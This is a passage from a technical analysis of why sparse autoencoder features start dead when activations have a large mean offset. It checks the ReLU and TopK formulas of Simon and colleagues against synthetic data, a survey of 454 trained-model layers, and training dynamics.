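The last row gives the limits as γ grows. The limit for TopK is 1 − k/n, because TopK selects the 64 features most closely aligned with μ on every token and the other 8,128 never fire.

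At moderate γ, competition between features causes far more deaths than negative shifts do. When γ is 2, fewer than 2% of features are negative on every token (dead by ReLU), but about 60% are positive on some token and still never reach the top 64. As γ rises, dead-by-ReLU features make up a larger share of the dead features. The two groups need different changes during training before they can fire.

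The TopK share also depends on dictionary width, unlike the ReLU share. If n rises from 8,192 to 32,768 while k stays at 64, t_k rises from 2.42 to 2.89. At γ = 5, the predicted share of dead features then rises from 94% to 98%. The number of live features rises only from about 480 to about 690, although the dictionary is four times as large.

### Whether signals are normal and equally spread

Both formulas assume that every feature's signals follow the same normal distribution across tokens. A theorem by Diaconis and Freedman gives conditions under which this is approximately true. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) states the theorem for a large set of fixed data points projected onto one random direction. If the points have nearly equal lengths and almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular, then for most directions the projected points approximately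 follow a normal distribution, with the same variance for each of these directions.

In an SAE, the data points are the centred tokens x − μ and the random direction is a feature's encoder row. Individual dimensions need not be normally distributed. Meckes gives the example of the corners of a cube centred on the origin, which meet the conditions even though each coordinate takes only two values.

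Activations may fail the condition on lengths, since some tokens can lie much further from μ than others. More generally, according to *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011), most projections look like a scale mixture, a blend of normal distributions with the same centre but different spreads. The paper also shows that Diaconis and Freedman's conditions for this are necessary as well as sufficient. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) adds that most projections look like a single normal distribution when the data's coordinates are independent.

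A scale mixture has more extreme values than a normal distribution with the same variance. Suppose 1% of tokens are three times as far from μ as the rest. A sample of 100,000 then contains 1,000 such tokens, and its largest signal is about 8.9 times the overall standard deviation, compared with 4.26 times for a normal distribution. At γ = 5, this would reduce the dead-by-ReLU share from 20% to about 4%. Simon and colleagues found such heavy-tailed signals in some real layers, where the formula predicts more dead features than there are.

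The condition on angles fails when most of the variance lies in a few directions. Meckes's version of the theorem replaces it with a limit on the variance along any single direction. Without such a limit, the variance of the signal can differ greatly between features. For feature i it is w_iᵀΣw_i, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and this variance equals ‖σ‖²/d only on average over random directions.

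The formula for the variance of such a product gives the size of the differences. If a network with 4,096 dimensions spread its variance evenly over 100 directions, the signal variances of different features would typically differ from their average by about 14%. With only four directions, they would differ by about 71%. A feature with a weak signal needs a smaller negative shift to be dead-by-ReLU, and it can fail to rank among the top k activations even with no mean offset.

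Even when both conditions hold, the theorem gives little information about extreme signals. For example, if centred tokens of equal length have 4,096 dimensions and variance spread evenly over all directions, inserting these values into Meckes's bound gives a guarantee for one suitably smooth function of the signal, scaled to have standard deviation 1. For more than 99% of random directions, the function's average is within 0.2 of its value under a normal distribution. This guarantee is too loose to constrain events with a probability of 0.00001, which determine the constant C. The value of 4.26 is therefore an assumption about the tails, and only measurements of the largest signals can test it.

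### Dependence between tokens

The calculation of C also treats the N evaluation tokens as independent. Neighbouring tokens in a text or a protein often have related activations, so 100,000 tokens may give a feature fewer than 100,000 independent chances to fire. If they are equivalent to only 1,000 independent tokens, C is 3.09 instead of 4.26.

Simon and colleagues consider the predictions insensitive to the exact cut-off, because C rises only from 3.7 to 4.8 as N goes from 10,000 to 1 million. Inserting their values of C into the formulas shows that this holds better for some features than for others:

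| Independent tokens N | C | Dead-by-ReLU, γ = 2 | Dead-by-ReLU, γ = 5 | Dead-by-ReLU, γ = 15 | Dead-by-TopK, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 6% | 27% | 42% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 3% | 23% | 40% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 1.7% | 20% | 39% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 0.9% | 17% | 38% | 52% |

At γ = 15, the sample size hardly matters because most shifts are too large for any realistic signal to overcome. At γ = 2, treating dependent tokens as independent could make the predicted TopK share much lower than the actual one. Heavy tails cause an error in the opposite direction, so the two may partly cancel in real data.

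The predicted share in the table also keeps falling as the sample grows. A normal distribution has no maximum, so a large enough sample would revive every feature under ReLU. The fall is slow, at about three percentage points for each tenfold increase in sample size when γ is 5. This is broadly compatible with the levelling off that Simon and colleagues observed at around 100,000 examples.

### The height of the TopK bar

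The TopK formula also relies on the assumption that the bar depends only on the shifts. This is reasonable at large γ, but at small γ the bar comes out too low. Simon and colleagues do not correct for this, though the correction is short.

On a given token, TopK ranks the features by their whole pre-activations, w_i · x. These are projections of the fixed vector x onto random directions, so across features they are nearly normal with standard deviation ‖x‖/√d. The level that separates the k largest from the rest is therefore

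t_k‖x‖/√d

and not t_k‖μ‖/√d. The winners on a token tend to have both a large shift and a favourable signal, which puts the bar higher than the shifts alone would.

After scaling to equal length, which does not change the ranking of the features, ‖x‖ is the same for every token. This bar is then almost the same on every input, whatever the value of γ. Since ‖x‖² now equals ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖² for every token,

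‖x‖ = ‖μ‖√(1 + 1/γ²)

Using this bar in the derivation replaces t_k with t_k√(1 + 1/γ²):

P(dead-by-TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k√(1 + 1/γ²) − C/γ)

For k = 64, n = 8,192 and N = 100,000, the two versions give:

| γ | Bar from the shifts alone | Bar from the whole pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3% | 20% |
| 2 | 61% | 72% |
| 3 | 84% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 95% |
| 15 | 98% | 98% |

At γ = 1, the factor √(1 + 1/γ²) is 1.41 and raises t_k from 2.42 to 3.42. A feature then dies if its shift is below −0.84 standard deviations, instead of −1.84, so the predicted share rises from 3% to 20%. By γ = 5, the factor is only 1.02, and the predictions with and without it nearly agree.

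The correction removes only one of the approximations. At γ = 1, using 1,000 independent tokens instead of 100,000 would raise even the uncorrected prediction from 3% to about 25%, while heavy-tailed signals could lower it. The correction may therefore not bring the prediction closer to measured death rates. Simon and colleagues compared their measurements only with the uncorrected formula.

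## Tests on synthetic activations

Simon and colleagues tested both formulas on artificial activations, where they could change the mean offset while holding everything else fixed. Layers of real networks that differ in γ also differ in many other ways, so a link between γ and feature death across those layers could have another cause.

### The generator

Each artificial activation vector has 50 dimensions and follows the equation

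x = Fᵀc + μ_outlier

The matrix F holds 100 random directions of length one, which stand for the concepts a network might represent. The vector c holds one coefficient for each direction. For every sample, the generator picks 5 directions at random and gives each a coefficient equal to 0.5 plus the absolute value of a standard normal draw. The other 95 coefficients are zero. There are twice as many directions as dimensions, so the directions overlap, as they do in superposition.

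The last term, μ_outlier, is the same for every sample. It is a chosen constant in one dimension and zero in the other 49, so a large constant creates an outlier dimension. Simon and colleagues varied this constant to cover values of γ from about 1 to 50. AlphaFold3's γ of about 15 is well within this range.

Placing the whole offset in one dimension costs no generality at initialisation, because the distribution of shifts depends only on the length of μ.

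### An offset of 63

The constant needed for a given γ depends on the spread of the sparse part, Fᵀc. The following calculation of that spread is not in the paper. The average squared coefficient is 1 + 0.80 + 0.25 ≈ 2.05. Random directions are at right angles on average, so the average squared length of the sparse part is the sum of the average squares of the five active coefficients, or about 10.2.

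Part of that belongs to the mean, because the coefficients are never negative. Each direction has an average coefficient of 0.065, counting the samples on which it is inactive. A sum of 100 random unit vectors has a length of about 10, so the mean of the sparse part has a length of about 0.65. Subtracting its square leaves

‖σ‖² ≈ 10.2 − 0.4 = 9.8, so ‖σ‖ ≈ 3.1

Without the constant, γ would be only about 0.2. A constant of about 63 raises it to 20.

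At γ = 20, a feature's weight on the outlier dimension almost entirely determines whether it can fire. A typical weight has magnitude 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, which gives a shift of about 9 in either direction. The signal has a standard deviation of only 0.44, and the largest of 100,000 normally distributed signals would be about 1.9. Any feature with a weight below −0.03 on that dimension therefore has almost no chance of firing. Under the ReLU formula, 42% of features fall in this group.

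### Death rates as the offset grows

At initialisation, the share of dead features always rose with γ, and Simon and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 1.0. Only the constant changed between these data sets, so the larger offset must have caused the additional dead features. Isolating the cause in this way is the design's main advantage over a comparison of real layers.

However, the perfect correlation alone is weak support for the formula. If the starting weights and the sparse parts stay the same while the constant grows, every feature with a negative weight on the outlier dimension gets a lower pre-activation on every sample. Features that are already dead-by-ReLU stay dead and more features die, so the count would almost certainly rise. Many other formulas would predict the same order.

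Predicting the size of the death rate is a harder test, because the formulas contain no constants fitted to the data. Simon and colleagues found that Φ(−C/γ) closely matched the dead-by-ReLU share, which levelled off near 50%. The dead-by-TopK share kept rising towards its ceiling of 1 − k/n. The TopK formula became tight above γ = 3, where its simplifying assumption that shifts alone determine the threshold for entering the top k makes little difference.

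### Varying the dictionary width and k

Simon and colleagues repeated the measurement with dictionaries 10, 25, 50 and 100 times as wide as the input, and with k set to 5, 16, 32, 64 and 100. In all 20 combinations, more features died as γ increased.

Width and k enter only the TopK formula. For the extremes of the sweep, with 100 input dimensions and C = 4.26, it gives:

| Features | k | Dead-by-TopK, γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Ceiling |
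|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 67% | 86% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 67% | 96% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 58% | 93% | 98.3% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 88% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

These shares include dead-by-ReLU features, whose share at a given γ is the same in every row.

Simon and colleagues describe the death rate as a function of γ alone for both kinds of death. For TopK, this holds only when the ratio of k to n is fixed. At γ = 2, the predicted share of dead features ranges from 20% to 88% depending on that ratio, so dead features could be a minor problem for one SAE and a severe one for another trained on the same activations. By γ = 20, most features are dead in all four cases.

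### Varying the spread instead of the mean

In the experiments so far, the spread stayed the same, so a higher γ always came with a larger offset. Features could therefore have died because of the offset's absolute size rather than γ. To separate the two, Simon and colleagues ran a second sweep in which they held the offset at 50 and varied the spread. A spread of 25 gives γ = 2, and a spread of 2.5 gives γ = 20. Death rates still varied with γ and followed the same curves as before, which means that the ratio of offset to spread determines them, rather than either quantity alone.

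This result may have been unavoidable. If the experimenters reduced the spread from 3.1 to 2.5 by multiplying every coefficient by 0.8, each vector in the data set with an offset of 50 is 0.8 times a vector from a data set with a spread of 3.1 and an offset of about 63. Rescaling does not change which features are dead when the biases are zero, so the same features are dead in both data sets.

In that case, the second sweep illustrates a property of the SAE's equations and would mainly detect errors in the code. Simon and colleagues say that they varied the standard deviation of each dimension, but they don't say how. If they replaced the sparse part with a different kind of variation, such as independent normal noise, the agreement is stronger evidence, because the shape of the data also changed.

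### Which settings produced the main result

The default settings that Simon and colleagues list for synthetic data do not match their main results plot. The defaults are 100 features and k = 5, which limit the dead-by-TopK share to at most 95%. The plot marks a ceiling of 99.2%, which is correct for their real-network settings of 8,192 features and k = 64. They do not give the dictionary size used for the synthetic points in either the main text or the caption.

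The choice makes a large difference to the predicted TopK shares, which again include dead-by-ReLU features:

| γ | Dead-by-ReLU, either setting | Dead-by-TopK, 100 features, k = 5 | Dead-by-TopK, 8,192 features, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 31% | 61% |
| 3 | 8% | 59% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 79% | 94% |
| 20 | 42% | 92% | 98.6% |
| 50 | 47% | 94% | 99.0% |

The experiment probably used the larger dictionary. With 100 features, the measured shares would have levelled off about four points below the marked ceiling, and a curve approaching 99.2% would not have fitted them closely. Another synthetic experiment comparing learning rates at γ = 40 explicitly uses 8,192 features and k = 64.

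Other synthetic runs probably did use the defaults. In a training run at γ = 2, the dead-by-TopK share falls most steeply starting from about 25%. With dead-by-ReLU features excluded, the formula gives 30% at initialisation for the default settings and 59% for the larger dictionary.

An experiment can also test the formula more precisely with a larger dictionary. If each feature has a 42% chance of being dead, the share of dead features in a single dictionary of 100 typically differs from 42% by about 5 percentage points by chance. With 8,192 features, the typical difference is about half a percentage point. A close match in one small dictionary would therefore be partly luck, unless the experimenters averaged over several.

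In another discrepancy, the plot titles for the two sweeps list 100 input dimensions instead of the default 50. This should not affect the comparison with theory, because the number of dimensions cancels out of both formulas.

### How closely the data meet the formulas' assumptions

The formulas assume that samples are independent and that every feature has a similar signal variance. The generator draws each sample independently, so 100,000 samples give a feature 100,000 separate chances to fire. It also uses 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, all equally likely to be active, so even the direction with the most variance accounts for only about 6% of the total.

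The signals are further from a normal distribution, because each is a sum of only five terms. Their excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is about 0.5, against 0 for a normal distribution. By a rough estimate, the largest of 100,000 signals would be about 5 standard deviations above zero instead of 4.26. That would lower the expected dead-by-ReLU share from 20% to 16% at γ = 5, and from 42% to 40% at γ = 20. Simon and colleagues describe the match as close but don't report the size of the error, so there may be a gap this large.

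The close agreement is still a useful check on the derivation. It suggests that, even in 50 dimensions, the normal approximation for shifts causes much less error than the general bound allows. But it provides little evidence about how the formulas perform on real activations, since the experiment does not test them when their assumptions fail badly.

Other generators imitate real activations more closely. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include concepts that often occur together, concepts that imply others (a poodle is also a dog), and a few very common concepts among many rare ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a sparse sum similar to the one above, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. In one version, the chance that a direction is active ranges from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, to reflect the long-tailed activations found in practice.

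Some of these properties could change the death rate at initialisation. If many concepts occur together, more of the variance lies along the directions they share, so signal variances differ more between features. A very common concept can also create a mean offset without any added constant. If a concept is present with probability p and always has the same strength, its mean divided by its standard deviation is √(p/(1 − p)). This ratio is 3 when the concept is present in 90% of samples and about 10 when it is present in 99%. In the generator used by Simon and colleagues, every concept is present in 5% of samples, so nearly all of the offset comes from the added constant.

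## Tests on 454 layers of trained models

Simon and colleagues also counted dead features on the activations of 19 trained models, where concepts occur together, neighbouring tokens are related and the experimenters don't set the offset. Death rates again rose with γ. The ReLU formula predicted the death rate to within about one percentage point on some layers, but overestimated it by 10 or more points on others.

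### The models and the measurements

The survey covers 87 layers from five language models, 121 from five vision models, 183 from seven protein models and 63 from two genomic models. Simon and colleagues left out each model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and used only one layer of AlphaFold3. They extracted activations for 10 million tokens per model. The language models processed web text, the vision models processed small photographs of ten kinds of object from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and most of the protein models processed sequences from the Swiss-Prot database.

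The choice of inputs affects γ, because anything that all the inputs have in common can add to the activation mean. A vision model may therefore have a lower γ on images more varied than those in CIFAR-10. The comparison between γ and feature death is still fair, since both are measured on the same data.

For each layer, Simon and colleagues initialised an SAE with random weights and, without training it, counted the features that fired on none of 100,000 held-out tokens. The SAEs had 8,192 features and k = 64. To compute γ, they first rescaled every token's activation vector to the same length. As with the synthetic data, they fitted no constants to the results.

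### Death rates by model

Simon and colleagues list one layer of each model, with these death rates at initialisation:

| Model | Type | Layers in survey | Layer listed | Dead-by-TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | Protein | 1 | Pairformer | 99.0% |
| ESM3 | Protein | 47 | 1 | 98.9% |
| ESM2-3B | Protein | 35 | 1 | 98.1% |
| Evo1 | Genomic | 31 | 14 | 95.9% |
| ESM2-650M | Protein | 32 | 1 | 91.6% |
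| DINOv3-B | Vision | 11 | 1 | 86.4% |
| ESM2-35M | Protein | 11 | 1 | 82.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | Vision | 39 | 1 | 74.6% |
| ModernBERT | Language | 21 | 5 | 67.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Vision | 37 | 4 | 61.4% |
| ProGen2-base | Protein | 26 | 1 | 59.5% |
| DINOv2-L | Vision | 23 | 1 | 55.8% |
| DINOv2-B | Vision | 11 | 1 | 54.9% |
| ModernBERT-Large | Language | 27 | 25 | 51.3% |
| ProGen2-large | Protein | 31 | 1 | 51.0% |
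| gLM2 | Genomic | 32 | 27 | 49.0% |
| GPT-2 | Language | 11 | 11 | 32.7% |
| Pythia-410M | Language | 23 | 18 | 10.3% |
| Pythia-70M | Language | 5 | 2 | 3.6% |

These shares appear to include dead-by-ReLU features, as they do for Evo1.

The listed layer is the one with the most dead features after mean-centring, so its rate before centring is neither the model's average nor its maximum. In DINOv3-7B, for example, layer 4 starts with 87.6% of its features dead, compared with 74.6% for the listed layer. In GPT-2 and nine other models, every layer has 0.0% dead features after centring. The layers therefore tie at that level of rounding, and the choice of layer is little guide to how bad the problem was before centring.

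The 32.7% for GPT-2 comes from an untrained SAE on layer 11, so it is consistent with the near-zero rate that Simon and colleagues report elsewhere for a trained SAE on layer 6 of the same model.

In their ICML lay summary, Simon and colleagues say feature death is a problem especially in biology and vision. Language models do have the three lowest rates in the table, but ModernBERT, also a language model, starts with more dead features than three of the five vision models.

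The share of dead features can vary as much between layers of one model as between different models. SAEs on DINOv3-B start with 86.4% dead features in layer 1 and 57.6% in layer 3. In ModernBERT-Large, the share is 51.3% in layer 25 and 34.5% in layer 20. After training, SAEs on ESM3 have over 80% dead features in early layers and under 20% in later ones. The layers of one model process the same inputs, and the SAE settings were identical, so the differences must come from each layer's activations rather than from the type of data or the SAE.

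### How well γ ranks the layers

Across all 454 layers, the Spearman correlation between γ and the death rate is 0.89 for dead-by-TopK features and 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU features. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and it is 1 when ranking the layers by γ gives the same order as ranking them by death rate.

Ties probably explain part of the difference between the two coefficients. At γ = 1, the ReLU formula predicts 0.08 dead features in a dictionary of 8,192, so most layers with γ below 1 should have none and therefore tie. The TopK formula predicts about 265 at the same γ, so counts can differ between layers.

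As with the synthetic data, a rank correlation cannot show whether the predicted rates are correct, because many other formulas would put the layers in the same order. The coefficients support using γ to identify the layers at greater risk, but they do not confirm the exact shape of the predicted curves.

Simon and colleagues say that the relationship also holds within model families, which matters because differences between a few families could produce a high correlation across the whole set. The only correlation they give between γ and feature death within a single model is −0.61 for DINOv3-7B, which they calculated without rescaling the tokens.

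### Predicted and measured rates

Simon and colleagues report both γ and the death rate for only a few layers, so the size of the predictions can be checked only on those. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, for which the TopK formula predicts 98% dead features. They report a death rate of 98% in the text and 99.0% in the table. Layer 9 of ESM3 has nearly the same γ and also starts with about 98% of its features dead.

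This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curve is almost flat near its ceiling of 99.2%. The formula gives 98% at a γ of about 12 and 99% at a γ of about 46, so a measured rate between 98% and 99% would have fitted almost any γ in that range.

For layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, the TopK formula predicts that 97% of features are dead at initialisation. Simon and colleagues report 83% for ESM3. They don't name the layer, but they use layer 24 for ESM3 in their other experiments. If the 83% is also for layer 24, the formula's prediction is 14 percentage points too high.

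GPT-2 allows an indirect check at low γ. Under the TopK formula, its 32.7% dead features in layer 11 correspond to a γ of about 1.5, which implies an average cosine similarity between tokens of about 0.69. Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.485 in layer 6 and 0.885 in layer 12, so 0.69 is plausible for layer 11. The check is loose because the two groups used different texts and may number the layers differently.

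Simon and colleagues found that the share of dead-by-ReLU features in most layers is close to the predicted value, Φ(−C/γ). The clearest exceptions are layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M with γ between about 5 and 15, where the share is 5 to 15 percentage points lower than predicted.

### How heavy tails rescue features

The formula assumes that the largest of 100,000 signals is about 4.26 standard deviations above zero, as it would be for a normal distribution. Simon and colleagues tested this assumption on two layers of ESM3 by projecting the activations onto random feature directions. For one direction, the largest signal was 4.5 standard deviations in layer 8, close to the assumed value, but 8.3 in layer 29. Across 5,000 random directions in layer 29, the median largest signal was 8.0 standard deviations.

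A feature whose shift is 6 signal standard deviations below zero fires only on tokens with a signal above 6. If signals are normally distributed, the chance of this is about one in a billion per token, so the feature will almost certainly not fire on any of the 100,000 tokens. In layer 29, however, several tokens have signals above 6. On a token with a signal of 8, the pre-activation is −6 + 8 = 2 standard deviations above zero, so the feature passes ReLU and fires.

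In a TopK SAE, passing ReLU would probably not be enough for the feature to fire. If γ is about 8 in layer 29, as it is in layer 24, a feature must reach about 2.42 × 8 ≈ 19 signal standard deviations above zero to enter the top 64. This one reaches only 2, so it would still be dead, but because it misses the top 64 rather than because ReLU zeroes it. Even in a ReLU SAE, it would fire on only a handful of tokens in 100,000, which is enough to count as alive but leaves very little data to train it on.

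Simon and colleagues do not put the larger maximum back into their formulas, but doing so shows whether heavy tails are a large enough effect to explain the errors. The following table replaces 4.26 with 8:

| γ | Dead-by-ReLU, largest signal 4.26 | Dead-by-ReLU, largest signal 8 | Dead-by-TopK, largest signal 4.26 | Dead-by-TopK, largest signal 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 5% | 94% | 79% |
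| 8 | 30% | 16% | 97% | 92% |
| 15 | 39% | 30% | 98% | 97% |

The TopK shares include dead-by-ReLU features. The predicted dead-by-ReLU share falls by 9 to 14 points, about the size of the larger errors in ESM3 and ESM2-650M, so heavy tails are enough to explain those errors. They explain the error at layer 24 of ESM3 less completely. The adjusted TopK formula still gives 92% there, well above the 83% that is probably this layer's share. Some of the remaining gap may come from the TopK formula's simplified bar, which treats the winners as nearly the same on every token, although a token far from the mean can have quite different winners.

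### Using kurtosis to find the affected layers

Measuring the largest signal takes many random projections, so Simon and colleagues looked for a warning sign that takes less computation. They computed the excess kurtosis of each activation dimension, which takes a single pass over the data. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's standardised values, minus 3, so a normal distribution scores zero. Across layers, the kurtosis of the dimensions has a correlation of 0.97 with the kurtosis of the signals.

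Kurtosis also identifies the layers where the formula fails. It correlates with the size of the overprediction at 0.78 in ESM3 and 0.62 in ESM2-650M. (Simon and colleagues report both coefficients as negative, apparently because they subtract the predicted rate from the measured one.) Layers with a kurtosis near zero match the ReLU formula to within 1%, and those above 0.5 have 5–9% fewer dead features than it predicts. Simon and colleagues give a wider range, 5–15%, for the affected layers as a whole and don't explain the difference.

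The match at low kurtosis is better evidence for the formula than either correlation across the survey, because it concerns the actual share of dead features. Simon and colleagues give no comparable error for the TopK formula on real layers.

In ESM3, kurtosis peaks at about 1.4 in the middle of the network, between layers 17 and 31, while activations in early and late layers are close to normally distributed. In ESM2-650M, by contrast, kurtosis is above 3 in layers 0 and 1 and low in later layers. Simon and colleagues suggest that the early layers still reflect the embedding, which looks up one fixed vector for each kind of token. Activations that take only a few distinct values can be far from normally distributed.

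They conclude that the ReLU formula is a useful upper bound, and a close approximation when kurtosis is below about 0.3, as it is in most of the 454 layers. They observed this upper bound in their tests, but it is not mathematically guaranteed. For example, if γ is 2 and the activations vary along only one direction, at right angles to μ, with normally distributed values, about 14% of features would be dead-by-ReLU, compared with the 1.7% that the formula predicts. This is because a feature almost at right angles to that direction has hardly any signal, so even a small negative shift keeps it from firing. Related tokens also increase the number of dead features, because they provide fewer independent chances to fire.

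### How much independent evidence the layers provide

The 454 layers are not independent observations, because in most of these networks each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, and an offset that appears early can persist to the end. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* gives an example from Bird-MAE, an audio model for birdsong that is not in the survey. One of its 1,024 dimensions jumps to about 2,200 after the first of 24 blocks and stays abnormally large in every later block. A survey that included this model would count nearly the same offset more than 20 times.

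With 454 independent observations, a Spearman correlation of 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.91. With 19, one for each model, the interval widens to roughly 0.72 to 0.96. The association is clear either way, but its strength is much less certain than it would be if all 454 layers were independent.

The models also have very unequal weight in the published correlation. ESM3 contributes 47 of the 454 layers, Pythia-70M contributes 5, and AlphaFold3, the most severe case, contributes 1. The four ESM2 and ESM3 models together contribute 125, more than a quarter of the total. Weighting each model equally could raise or lower the correlation.

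### Other properties that vary with γ

A layer with a high γ may have other properties that kill features, such as a low effective rank. When effective rank is low, most of the variance lies in few directions, so few features can compete for the top k. Simon and colleagues found this in Evo1 and in the early layers of several other models. Across the 19 layers in the table of death rates, the Spearman correlation between effective rank and the share of dead features is about −0.54, calculated from their figures. These layers are not a fair sample, because the selection method favours low-rank layers. Still, the correlation shows that γ is not the only measure associated with feature death, and Simon and colleagues report no analysis of the survey that separates γ from effective rank.

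This uncertainty mostly concerns dead-by-TopK features. With zero biases, a dead-by-ReLU feature has a pre-activation of zero or less on every token, so its average pre-activation, w · μ, is negative unless every pre-activation is exactly zero. If μ were zero, the pre-activations would average zero, and any feature whose pre-activations weren't all zero would be positive on some token. Low rank and heavy tails can change how large an offset is needed to make a feature dead-by-ReLU, but some offset is always needed. A feature can be dead-by-TopK even when μ is zero, because its pre-activation may not be among the k largest on any token. Death by TopK therefore has more possible causes, and it also has the higher of the two correlations in the survey.

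### Observations from other groups

As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the survey or published measurements of γ on other models, though a few observations are relevant to some of the survey's findings.

OSU NLP Group found that about 80% of the features in their TopK SAEs on Bird-MAE were dead from the start of training. Over 300,000 tokens from layer 14, the outlier dimension ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. They did not calculate γ, but it would be about 3 or more even with the widest spread these ranges allow. Training worked normally when they used activations taken after a LayerNorm step that almost removes this dimension. This fits the explanation by Simon and colleagues, although OSU NLP Group were trying to fix a problem with a new model rather than test a theory. The result can't be used to test the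 formula because they give neither the dictionary size nor k.

For comparison, they used layer 14 of DINOv3 ViT-L, which they describe as well-behaved. In the two other sizes of DINOv3 in the survey, most features are dead at initialisation in some early layers. The model family is therefore a poor guide to how many features will start dead in a particular layer, and it is better to measure that layer directly.

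Simon and colleagues report that Lu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had already found dimensions with a high mean and low variance in ESMFold, another protein model. This supports the claim that such offsets occur in protein models outside the survey, but it does not support the predicted death rates.

Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that massive activations can place up to 99.9% of the activation variance along a single direction, and that separately trained SAEs reconstruct this part of the activations from different sets of features. They measured how unevenly the variance is spread, whereas γ compares the mean with the total variance. A layer can score high on either measure without scoring high on the other, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the relationship between γ and feature death.

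## What training does to features born dead

Training revives born-dead features on some activations but not on others, although a dead feature gets no gradient of its own. An SAE on layer 11 of GPT-2 starts with about a third of its features dead, and one on layer 5 of ModernBERT starts with about two-thirds dead. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on one mid-network layer of each model, not on these two layers, and report that they could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried. On many protein and vision models, most features were still dead after training, even with the best settings.

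### How a feature can revive without a gradient

A dead feature's own weights stay fixed, so it can start firing only if another part of the SAE changes. For a dead-by-ReLU feature, that part must be the shared bias b, because nothing else in its pre-activation, w_i · (x − b) + b_enc,i, can change. A feature that is dead only because of TopK already has a positive pre-activation on some token, so it can also start firing if the pre-activations of enough live features fall below its own on that token.

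Simon and colleagues separated these two routes by training SAEs on synthetic activations with γ = 20. They trained some normally, some with the bias frozen at its starting value and some with AuxK, using ten random seeds. In all three conditions, the share of dead-by-TopK features fell steeply at around 100,000 steps, and these features had revived by about 200,000. The share of dead-by-ReLU features declined only slowly in normal training and was still above zero when the run ended at 2 million steps. With the bias frozen, dead-by-ReLU features never revived.

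With the bias frozen, dead-by-ReLU features were certain to stay dead, because nothing in their pre-activation could change. With TopK, moving the bias changes the ranking of the features, so it could have been what brought dead features back into the top k. Freezing it made almost no difference, which is good evidence that they return because the pre-activations of the features already in the top k shrink.

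This largely explains why features born dead in the language models can return quickly. The death rate in layer 11 of GPT-2 implies a γ of about 1.5, at which the ReLU formula predicts that only 0.2% of features are dead-by-ReLU. For layer 5 of ModernBERT, the same calculation gives a γ of about 2.2 and about 2% dead-by-ReLU. Nearly all of the born-dead features in these layers are therefore above zero on some tokens but lose the competition with other features. In AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, the formula predicts that 39% of features are below zero on every token.

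### How the winners shrink

At the start of training, the features with the largest shifts are in the top k on every token, so they receive all the gradient. They soon learn to reconstruct μ, which makes up most of every activation vector. Simon and colleagues keep each decoder column at length one, so these features' activations grow to reconstruct all of μ, which raises the score needed to enter the top k. Once the features reconstruct nearly all of μ, their activations drop and the required score falls sharply, so features that had never ranked high enough begin to fire.

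It is less clear why the activations drop. In one passage, Simon and colleagues say that the bias takes over part of μ, but freezing the bias barely changes when the collapse happens. Another possible reason, which they do not test, is that a single decoder column pointing along μ can reconstruct it alone. The other features that fire on every token would then no longer need to contribute, and the k-th largest score would fall.

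### How far the bias has to move

Suppose the bias has learned a fraction c of the mean, so that b = cμ. The pre-activation of a dead-by-ReLU feature whose encoder bias is still zero is then

w_i · (x − cμ) = (1 − c) w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

Once the bias has learned a fraction c of μ, the shift is multiplied by 1 − c and the signal is unchanged. At γ = 20, a typical feature starts with a shift of about 20 signal standard deviations. If that shift is negative, the feature can fire only once the shift has shrunk to less than about 4.26 standard deviations, which requires the bias to have learned 79% of μ.

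For the dictionary as a whole, shrinking every shift by 1 − c has the same effect as reducing γ by that factor. The share of features that were born dead-by-ReLU and are still dead is therefore

Φ(−C / ((1 − c)γ))

Simon and colleagues measured how much of μ the bias had learned but did not make this calculation. Combining their measurements with the formula gives:

| γ | Share of μ learned by the bias | Born dead-by-ReLU | Of all features, still dead |
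|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% after 200,000 steps | 20% | about 0% |
| 20 | 87% after 1 million steps | 42% | 5% |
| 20 | 90% after 2 million steps | 42% | 2% |
| 30 | 50–70% after 2 million steps | 44% | 32–39% |

Most of the features that revive do so late. At γ = 20, moving the bias halfway to μ would lower the share of dead features only from 42% to 34%, which agrees with the slow decline in the experiment. The bias can therefore move toward μ for a long time with little change in the number of dead features.

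The table leaves out features that die during training. Simon and colleagues found that at γ of 30 or more, between 75% and 90% of all features were still dead after 2 million steps, or about 8 billion samples.

### Why the bias learns slowly

A feature can learn μ with much smaller weight changes than the bias can. If one dimension has a mean of 63, raising a feature's encoder weight on that dimension by 0.01 raises its pre-activation by 0.63 on every token, while the same increase in the bias for that dimension changes the bias's contribution to the reconstruction by only 0.01.

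The gradients contain the same asymmetry. Write e = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error and d_i for the decoder column of a feature that fires. For one token,

∂L/∂w_i = −2(e · d_i)(x − b)

∂L/∂b_enc,i = −2(e · d_i)

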